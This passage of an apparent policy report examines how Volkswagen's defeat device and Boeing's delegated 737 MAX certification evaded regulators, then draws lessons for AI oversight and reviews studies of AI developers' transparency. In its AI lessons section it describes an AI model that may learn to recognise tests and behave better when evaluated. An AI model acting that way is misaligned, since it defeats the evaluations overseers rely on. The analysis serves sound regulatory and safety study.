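In the United States, carmakers test their own cars. To sell a new model, a company needs a certificate from the EPA, so it runs the official test, sends the agency its results and signs a statement that the cars meet the standards. California's Air Resources Board issues a separate approval for sales in that state. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the EPA repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others because the risk looks higher.

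A carmaker must tell the EPA about any part or software that changes how the emission controls work in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these features are legitimate, since an engine may need different settings while it starts. Legally, a feature is a defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as preventing damage to the vehicle. The EPA won't certify a car with a defeat device, but it relies on carmakers to disclose these features.

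Europe used outside testers, but they weren't very independent. A national authority approved each new model for sale throughout the EU, based on tests that a firm called a technical service carried out or watched. Carmakers chose and paid these firms, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Most of the testing took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, where carmakers could test a car many times before inviting anyone to watch the final run. The auditors cite a European Parliament inquiry which found that the authorities and technical services did only the minimum checks the law required, and that fees made up a significant part of their revenue.

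In both the American and European tests, the car ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds called a cycle. The main American cycle took 31 minutes and never went above 91 km/h. The European one covered 11 kilometres in 20 minutes. Fixed cycles let regulators compare cars, but the cycles were public, so engineers knew which speeds and accelerations would count. American regulators had added cycles with harder acceleration and with the air conditioning on, but those were public too. Software could also detect the rollers, because the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still.

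### West Virginia University's road tests

Researchers in Europe had found that diesel cars on some routes emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads, where the limits were stricter. The university's award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

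Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Two were rented and one came from a private owner, and scans found no engine faults in any of them. The published study didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst polluters as Volkswagens. The two Volkswagens had the same 2.0-litre engine but different systems for removing nitrogen oxides.

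The team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The routes included a motorway, city streets and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. The team also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres to Seattle and back.

On the five routes, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly met the limit but emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road. When the team ran the standard cycle on the two Volkswagens at California's official laboratory, both passed, with one emitting about half the limit and the other less than 40% of it.

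Some innocent explanations for the excess emissions looked weak. The road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. One Los Angeles route closely followed the streets that engineers had used to design the American test cycle, so unusual driving couldn't easily account for the excess there. On the way to Seattle, the Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its emission controls could work outside the laboratory.

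But the tests didn't prove that anyone had cheated. The third car's result on the mountain road showed that hard driving conditions might also produce a large excess, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars. Establishing the cause required an explanation from Volkswagen.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and agreed to a statement of facts with the Justice Department. According to that statement, managers in its engine department realized in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the new American limits and attract enough buyers. Their engineers, borrowing an idea from Audi, wrote software that recognized the official test cycles. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limits during a test, but used a mode with much less effective emission controls on the road. Some engineers objected,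 but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the parts. They made the software better at detecting tests by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning, and later installed the new version in older cars. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that this update improved the cars.

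Volkswagen employees learned of the road tests in March 2014. California and the EPA asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told California officials that driving patterns and technical problems explained the excess emissions. Into 2015, the company kept offering repairs that it knew didn't address the real cause.

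After the road tests, regulators were asking the right question, but they got an honest answer only after they threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models for sale and an employee disobeyed instructions. On 19 August 2015, at a meeting in California, the employee ignored the script supervisors had approved and told officials that some cars treated their emissions differently in roller tests than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

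Even during the investigation, regulators sometimes took the company's word. In January 2015, California said it wouldn't approve Audi's larger 3.0-litre diesels for 2016 until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi falsely assured California of this on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency said a week after announcing the Volkswagen violation that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Tests at American and Canadian government laboratories then led directly to the discovery of the problem in the 3.0-litre cars, according to an EPA announcement reprinted by ScienceBlog. In November, Audi admitted that the cars had a defeat device.

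The statement of facts lists about 585,000 affected cars in the United States, and Volkswagen has admitted that 11 million were affected worldwide. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It also agreed to put about $2.9 billion into reducing pollution and $2 billion into electric cars, and to repair or remove most of the affected vehicles.

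Europe was far more lenient at first. By early 2019, no member state had fined a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, although German authorities had collected €1 billion from Volkswagen and €800 million from Audi on other grounds. The Dutch consumer authority imposed its maximum fine for unfair commercial practices, €450,000.

European courts have since been stricter. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that software which kept emission controls fully working only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device. In March 2023, it ruled that buyers of cars with illegal devices must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer for any damage they suffered. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

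### Why earlier checks failed

Volkswagen's cars had gone through several kinds of check before anyone drove them around Los Angeles with instruments in the back.

| Check | What it involved | Why it didn't expose the software |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's own tests | The company ran the official cycles and certified the results | The cars did meet the limit in test mode |
| List of emission control features | The company had to describe and justify each one | It left out the defeat device |
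| EPA retests | The agency repeated about 15% of carmakers' tests | The software recognized the official cycles |
| Tests of older cars | Testers put cars with at least 50,000 miles on the rollers | These tests also used the official cycles |
| European approval | A technical service carried out or watched a laboratory test | It didn't cover driving on the road |
| Internal objections | Engineers raised concerns with supervisors | The supervisors overruled them |

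Repeat measurements exposed auditors in Gujarat who had made up their readings, but the EPA's retests failed because Volkswagen's readings were real. Repeating every test instead of 15% would have produced the same results. The EPA needed to drive the cars in a way that the software wasn't programmed to detect as a test.

An audit of Volkswagen's files might not have been enough either. In 2012, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. As the company prepared to confess in 2015, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

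Officials in Europe had less excuse, because the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre had reported in 2011 that diesels emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission began developing a road test, but national authorities did not change their checks. In *See, hear, speak no evil*, the campaign group Transport & Environment summarized the evidence that German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourgish authorities gave to the European Parliament, and concluded that none of them had checked cars beyond the narrow approval test. When several countries retested diesels on the road after the scandal, almost all recent models were well over the limit, and some emitted more than ten times the limit.

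### Gaming the test legally

Carmakers could also improve their official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) figures without secret software, because the European test rules were so loose. They could remove side mirrors and roof racks from the test car, tape over its seams, overinflate the tyres and leave out heavy optional equipment. They could also tune an engine to run especially efficiently at the speeds in the test.

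A car's CO2 emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so researchers can compare the official figures with drivers' fuel records. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that road emissions were 4% above the official figures for cars registered in 2001 and about 37% above them for those registered in 2016. The European Court of Auditors cites an ICCT estimate that average official emissions fell by almost 31% over those years, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%.

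Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, tied the growing gap between cars' official and actual fuel consumption to government policy. They used records of 66 million fuel-station visits by more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. For cars built before 2007, the gap was small and fairly stable. The EU then announced limits on each carmaker's average CO2 emissions, and many countries began to tax cars according to their official CO2 figures. By the 2014 model year, the average gap was more than 50%. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official fuel economy since the new policies did not occur on the road.

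Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could help explain why this gap is larger than the ICCT's, but not why it grew so quickly after 2007 or why it grew by similar amounts for all carmakers. The same laboratory test had supplied the figures on consumer labels for about a decade with no comparable rise in the gap, but the figures became much less reliable once new policies based taxes and fines on them.

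Reynaert and Sallee also found that gaming the test benefited car buyers, even those who believed the official figures. In their simulation, a carmaker that meets a CO2 limit honestly has to sell more of its efficient models, so some customers end up with cars they like less. Gaming the test lets the carmaker avoid this and charge lower prices. Buyers who trust the official figures sometimes choose the wrong car, but this loss was about a tenth as large as the gain from lower prices.

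This result covers only what people gain or lose as car buyers, not the damage from the extra CO2, which Reynaert and Sallee put at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming each ton does $40 of harm. Governments that taxed cars by their official emissions also lost revenue. The simulation is worrying for regulators because customers who benefit from gaming have little reason to demand honest tests. It also suggests that a CO2 limit roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming when its competitors are honest.

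### Europe's reforms

The EU replaced its old laboratory cycle between 2017 and 2019. The new one lasts 30 minutes, reaches 131 km/h and takes account of optional equipment. New cars must also pass a nitrogen oxide test on public roads, using portable instruments in city, country and motorway traffic. The EU at first allowed diesels 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80, and then lowered the road limit to about 114. The Commission had proposed a temporary limit of 128.

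The road test seems to have reduced diesel emissions substantially. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met the 168-milligram limit, whereas the previous two generations of diesels had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams. The real improvement is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the test excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C. A carmaker could still design a car to be clean only under the test's conditions, so environmental groups want officials to test outside them as well.

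Repairing older cars achieved much less. Carmakers recalled more than 10 million vehicles in Europe, mostly for software updates. Automobile clubs tested nine of the updated cars on a motorway cycle and found that nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen by only 25% on average. The sample is small, but the European Court of Auditors found very few other published results.

National authorities must now test cars already in use, although the minimum numbers are low. A country has to check one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and only a fifth of the checked vehicles need an exhaust test. For the Netherlands, this came to three cars a year. The Commission's research centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models annually, about as many as the EPA had been testing before the scandal.

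The Commission also gained the power to review the work of national approval authorities, suspend or withdraw approvals, order recalls, and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle if a member state hasn't already fined them. Approved outside groups can run official tests too, but a set of portable instruments costs around €80,000. Cheaper roadside sensors are less accurate, though they can usually identify the worst polluters for further testing.

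For CO2, the EU has gone further. Since 2021, it has required almost every new car with an engine to carry a meter that records fuel use and distance travelled. Garages and inspectors collect the readings, and some cars send them to the manufacturer wirelessly. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Because the readings come from cars in everyday use, a carmaker can't improve them by preparing a special car for the laboratory.

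### What the fuel meters show

The new laboratory cycle is much closer to real driving than the old one, but the gap between official and real-world emissions has started to grow again. Díaz and colleagues found that combustion-engine cars, excluding plug-in hybrids, emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023. Drivers' records on the German website Spritmonitor show a smaller gap of 11% to 12%, with a similar upward trend.

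From 2018 to 2023, official emissions from new cars fell by 28%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Nearly all of the improvement on the road came from sales of electric cars. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16%, but estimated emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

The gap between official and on-road CO2 emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that owners can charge. Those registered in 2021 emitted about 3.7 times their official figure, and those registered in 2023 about five times. For 2024, they emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test, about six times as much, according to T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. T&E campaigns against counting these cars as clean, but the data come from the EU's fuel meters.

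The main cause is the official formula's assumption about how much owners drive on the battery. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams per kilometre on petrol and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that the owner will drive 85% of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 24 grams. If the owner rarely charges the car and drives only 25% of the distance on the battery, the real figure is 120 grams. The official figure can therefore be misleading even when the laboratory measures the car perfectly.

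The EU began to correct the formula in 2025 and plans a second correction in 2027. The published data only cover cars registered up to 2024, so they don't yet show whether the first correction worked. Carmakers lobbied in 2026 to cancel the second correction. The meters have made the problem very hard to deny, but politicians still have to agree to act on the readings.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

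AI regulators could copy the European road test by varying their own tests. They could keep some questions secret, change the wording and the tools available, and test outside the conditions developers expect. Varying the tests would make results harder to compare across models, so keeping some fixed tests as well would make sense.

Letting outsiders test the product is just as useful, and the West Virginia team did it cheaply. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission to rent its cars, and the company had no chance to prepare the cars for testing. Anyone can pay to use a released AI model too, but the model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see the questions, close a tester's account or change the model during a study. Safety filters may also block questions about dangerous biology, and the tester then learns about the filters but not what the model could do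 without them.

Measuring AI models in use would work best for common problems. An outside body could check a random sample of a chatbot's medical answers, for example, and compare the error rate with the one in the developer's report, as long as it protected users' privacy. Fuel meters work because every journey burns fuel, but so few conversations involve an attempt to make a virus that a random sample might include none.

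Volkswagen's deception required engineers to write software that detected tests, and there were emails, documents and witnesses to show what they had done. An AI model may learn to recognize tests without anyone at the company intending it. Investigators could then question every employee and read every file and find no evidence that anyone knew why the model behaved better in tests.

Regulators also need some way to make a developer explain a suspicious result. Volkswagen gave false explanations for more than a year and began to tell the truth only when it risked losing approval for its 2016 cars. The EU's AI Office could threaten to withdraw a developer's model, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power, so a developer there could keep selling its model while offering plausible explanations.

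## Aircraft certification: how Boeing's delegated safety work failed

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whereas the regulators Volkswagen deceived were checking its work from outside. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of weaknesses in the plane's flight-control software and hadn't told the agency.

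### How company employees come to act for the FAA

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA, which confirms that a design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate for each plane, which confirms that it is safe to fly. Federal law lets the agency delegate work on both. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA has used delegation for more than 50 years and has relied on it more as aircraft have become more complex. A designee, the person who does the delegated work, might compare Boeing's analysis of a wing part with the relevant rule and sign a finding that the part complies, and that signature counts as the FAA's own.

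For decades the FAA appointed individual designees itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, which came fully into use in 2009. Under this scheme, the FAA authorized a whole company, which chose its own designees and supervised them through its managers. The agency was supposed to delegate work on well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked under the scheme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

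The designees still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle FAA enforcement cases, in which the agency had found that some designees were representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. When Boeing surveyed its designees in November 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

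### The design of MCAS

The MAX was an updated version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger, repositioned engines made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

In the first design, MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by only about 0.6 degrees. Boeing had to rate the severity of an accidental activation, and for normal flight it chose "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure should occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic failure less than about once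 in a billion. No single fault may be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the lower rating let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments.

The rating depended on pilots noticing an unwanted activation and correcting it quickly. Federal guidance assumed they would respond within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but kept the assumption.

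The simulator tests were also too easy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the stabilizer without the other effects of a broken sensor. In a real failure, the control column would also shake to warn of a stall and the instruments would show conflicting speeds and altitudes, so the crews who died faced several problems at once.

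In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful because the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. The software could now move the stabilizer by about 2.5 degrees, four times as far as before. At low speed it no longer needed a high g-force to activate, so a wrong reading from just one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off. It could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. The House committee found that Boeing didn't redo its analysis of possible failures after this change. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the change, told the committee's staff that at the time he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly, and hadn't known about the ten-second test.

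Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions, but the company had a strong financial reason to keep pilot training short. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

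### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but didn't record that the crew had used the cut-off switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

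On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### What reached the FAA

| Subject | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether MCAS was a new function | In 2013, employees planned to call it an addition to an older system, to avoid more certification work and training. A designee agreed. | Officials gave MCAS little attention |
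| The ten-second simulator test | At least four designees knew of it | The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it |
| Faulty sensors and repeated activation | Designees raised concerns in 2015 and 2016, and colleagues dismissed some of them | The designee who raised both concerns in 2016 didn't pass them on |
| The more powerful MCAS | Two senior managers approved it | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and training officials didn't |
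| A warning light for disagreeing sensors, which didn't work on over 80% of MAX planes | Boeing found the fault in 2017, and a designee agreed to delay the repair until 2020 | Boeing disclosed it after the Lion Air crash |

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published a detailed timeline of the certification (DOT OIG, 2020). Boeing never submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 change to MCAS, according to a passage quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Engineers relying on the earlier documents were therefore judging a weaker version of MCAS than the one on the plane. They focused on features they considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA didn't review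 MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

But the FAA's flight-test staff, who had flown the plane, knew that MCAS had changed. This information didn't reach the colleagues who were deciding what pilots needed to learn. A fuller report from Boeing would have helped only if it had reached them.

The designees often broke no rule by staying silent, because nobody had required them to report doubts. The FAA later said it hadn't acted against the designees over the warning light because they "followed their approved process", in a reply quoted by the committee's Democratic leaders, DeFazio and Larsen. A designee could therefore leave the FAA badly informed even if every finding they signed was accurate.

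### Concealment, confusion or lack of expertise?

The official investigations agree on most of these facts but put the blame in different places. The House committee's Democratic staff ran the broadest investigation, covering sales contracts and factory schedules as well as engineering, and received about 600,000 pages of records. They blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. They found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 54% of those in the aircraft certification branch said the agency didn't delegate work appropriately.

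The DOT inspector general's February 2021 audit, which looked mainly at the FAA's procedures, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the process was weak. FAA guidance didn't adequately address new technology in old designs, and poor communication left the agency without a full understanding of Boeing's safety assessments. The audit also found that Boeing's designees weren't independent enough. The House committee's senior Republicans had already stressed, in a statement carried by the trade journal AJOT, that the FAA had followed its process and needed to re-examine its assumptions.

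The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, focused more on the FAA's own expertise. It reported in October 2019 that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers and that they had received information about MCAS in fragments. The team thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded extra scrutiny, because Boeing was using the stabilizer in a new way.

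Accident investigators began with the wreckage and flight data. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, missing information in the manual, a badly calibrated sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report on the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a central part but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. It also thought a bird had probably broken the plane's sensor.

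These explanations are mostly compatible. The evidence of concealment is strongest on pilot training, where Boeing had a clear motive and employees wrote down their plan to play down MCAS. Concealment is a much weaker explanation for the engineering failures. If the chief project engineer didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, Boeing probably hadn't fully understood the system either, and more honest reports to the FAA might have repeated its mistakes.

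Boeing told the House committee that it hadn't been required to share the documents describing the ten-second test. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, admitted to Congress that the company had made mistakes, but both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that the rules were defective if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

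### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, within the range of what Boeing might have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. Prosecutors also charged one of the pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

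The agreement would have ended the case after three years if Boeing had kept to its terms. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken them by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, largely because of its process for choosing an independent monitor. The department then offered an agreement without a guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and, as Fortune (2025) reported, could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor.

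O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal, but concluded that he had no legal basis to refuse. The victims' families lost their appeal in March 2026, and the appeals court declined to rehear the case in May. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments to families from a $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September.

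The fines were small compared with the cost of grounding the plane, which most estimates put at more than $20 billion. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to avoid the crashes, but that didn't prevent them because the people making the decisions didn't expect the plane to crash.

### Reforms and another accident

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with redesigned software that compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and lets pilots overpower it. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that, during the retesting, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA replied that the committee's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

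In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, with provisions that closely match what went wrong with MCAS. It restored the FAA's power to approve individual designees and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates findings on it.

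The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that what Boeing's senior managers said about safety did not match what other employees experienced. Boeing had reorganized the supervision of its designees, which made interference harder, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

In January 2024, when the review panel had nearly finished its work, a door plug covering an unused opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said the FAA's weak oversight had contributed. The inspector general found the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective", according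 to FLYING's *DOT Audit*, and made 16 recommendations.

This accident suggests that ending delegation would not be enough. The FAA had taken over the final check of every 737 MAX in 2019, so its own inspectors, not Boeing's designees, had certified the Alaska Airlines plane. A final inspection could not easily have revealed missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall, so someone had to notice the undocumented repair while it was happening.

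The agency responded by limiting MAX production to 38 planes a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). It has also been returning the final checks to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months in which the two had comparable findings, the FAA let Boeing issue all certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

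Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the FAA's. However, the FAA's announcement gave no defect counts, and Boeing's inspectors may have been more careful than they will be in a few years because they knew the agency was comparing the results. The comparison also covered only finished planes, so it isn't evidence that Boeing's designees would now report doubts about a new design.

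The FAA has kept more of the certification work on new designs for itself. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Two of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021 are still officially listed as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models. A newer dispute concerns an engine feature that twice filled MAX planes with smoke in 2023. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that FAA staff disagreed about the danger and that the inspector general wants the agency to do more.

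### The case for keeping delegation

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself. Even with the money, it would struggle to find people who knew a new plane as well as the engineers who designed it. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

Defenders also point to aviation's safety record. Between February 2009 and the first MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline, even though the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded that the delegation system was well established and should continue.

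The safety record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews deserve much of the credit. The staffing argument is stronger, but it justifies delegating routine findings, not letting the manufacturer decide which findings are routine. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and Boeing used that freedom to present MCAS as a minor addition.

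### AI rules without an approval

AI regulators don't approve models, so they mostly have nothing comparable to delegate. No California official has to sign off on a frontier model, and a company can release one in the EU without waiting for the AI Office to accept its Model Report. In this respect AI oversight is weaker than the system that failed at Boeing, because Boeing's designees had a formal duty to the FAA, while an AI developer's testers work only for the developer.

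A regulator that can withhold approval has a strong bargaining position, as regulators did with Volkswagen, but its approval can mislead people. Airlines and pilots trusted the MAX partly because the FAA had certified it. If Congress creates a regulator with the power to block models, as three current bills propose, a small staff would probably have to rely on developers' employees or private verifiers for much of the work. Lawmakers could follow the 2020 aviation law by having the regulator approve those people and protecting their right to contact it directly.

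Some lessons from MCAS apply even without an approval system. Developers change their models much more often than Boeing changed its planes. Suppose a developer rates a model's biological risk as low when the model can only answer questions, then gives it web access and the ability to order laboratory supplies. The first assessment may have been accurate, but it no longer describes the product. A regulator could list the kinds of change that require a new assessment, so that the developer doesn't decide alone whether a change matters.

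AI developers also make assumptions about people. A safety case for an AI agent may depend on an employee noticing a dangerous action and stopping it. Testing that employee with one obvious warning would repeat Boeing's mistake. A better test would place the warning among hundreds of routine alerts late in a shift and measure how long the employee takes to respond.

AI regulators would find it harder to copy aviation's way of setting safety targets. Engineers can use data from millions of flight hours to estimate how often a sensor fails, and after a crash, flight recorders usually show investigators what happened. No similar record exists for calculating how often an AI model will help someone make a virus, so a target of one failure in a billion uses would be little more than a guess. The FAA also had decades of experience and engineers who could have understood MCAS if someone had shown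 them the whole design. The AI Office has a small staff and might not be able to judge whether a developer's conclusion is right, even with a complete set of records.

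## Studies of what AI developers publish

Researchers have compared AI developers' documents with each other and with earlier versions. They have found missing test details, promises that companies weakened without saying so, and several releases that seemed to break a company's own rules. They usually can't verify a reported result, because companies publish so little to check it against.

### What a full report would contain

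Readers need a list of what belongs in a system card to judge whether one is complete. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a list and suggested who should receive each item. Only governments would see details of current and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all see test results, safety incidents and descriptions of safeguards, but a developer would have to share its own information to receive its rivals'.

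The list includes near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. Developers would also describe times when their safety procedures failed or nobody followed them. This is much broader than the incident reporting that California's SB 53 requires.

### Scoring companies on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the sources of training data to energy use and economic effects. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, gathered the information for six companies on their own, and let companies clarify their practices.

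The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Its fall in 2025 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change in method. The researchers began asking companies for reports, which led companies to publish information they had previously kept private. Some companies did become less open in 2025, including AI21 Labs, which stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training.

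Companies generally disclosed evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If a developer tests whether its model refuses 500 dangerous requests, and the model saw 400 of them in training, the model might refuse nearly all 500 but still answer a dangerous request worded differently.

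A high score on the index doesn't mean a model is safe. A company can earn points by describing its energy use and data suppliers, which doesn't help a regulator judge the risk from biological weapons. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how much effort a company put into the process.

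The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. The companies would have more reason to disclose more if customers assumed the worst about anything left out, as the economists' unraveling argument supposes.

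### How companies revise their safety frameworks

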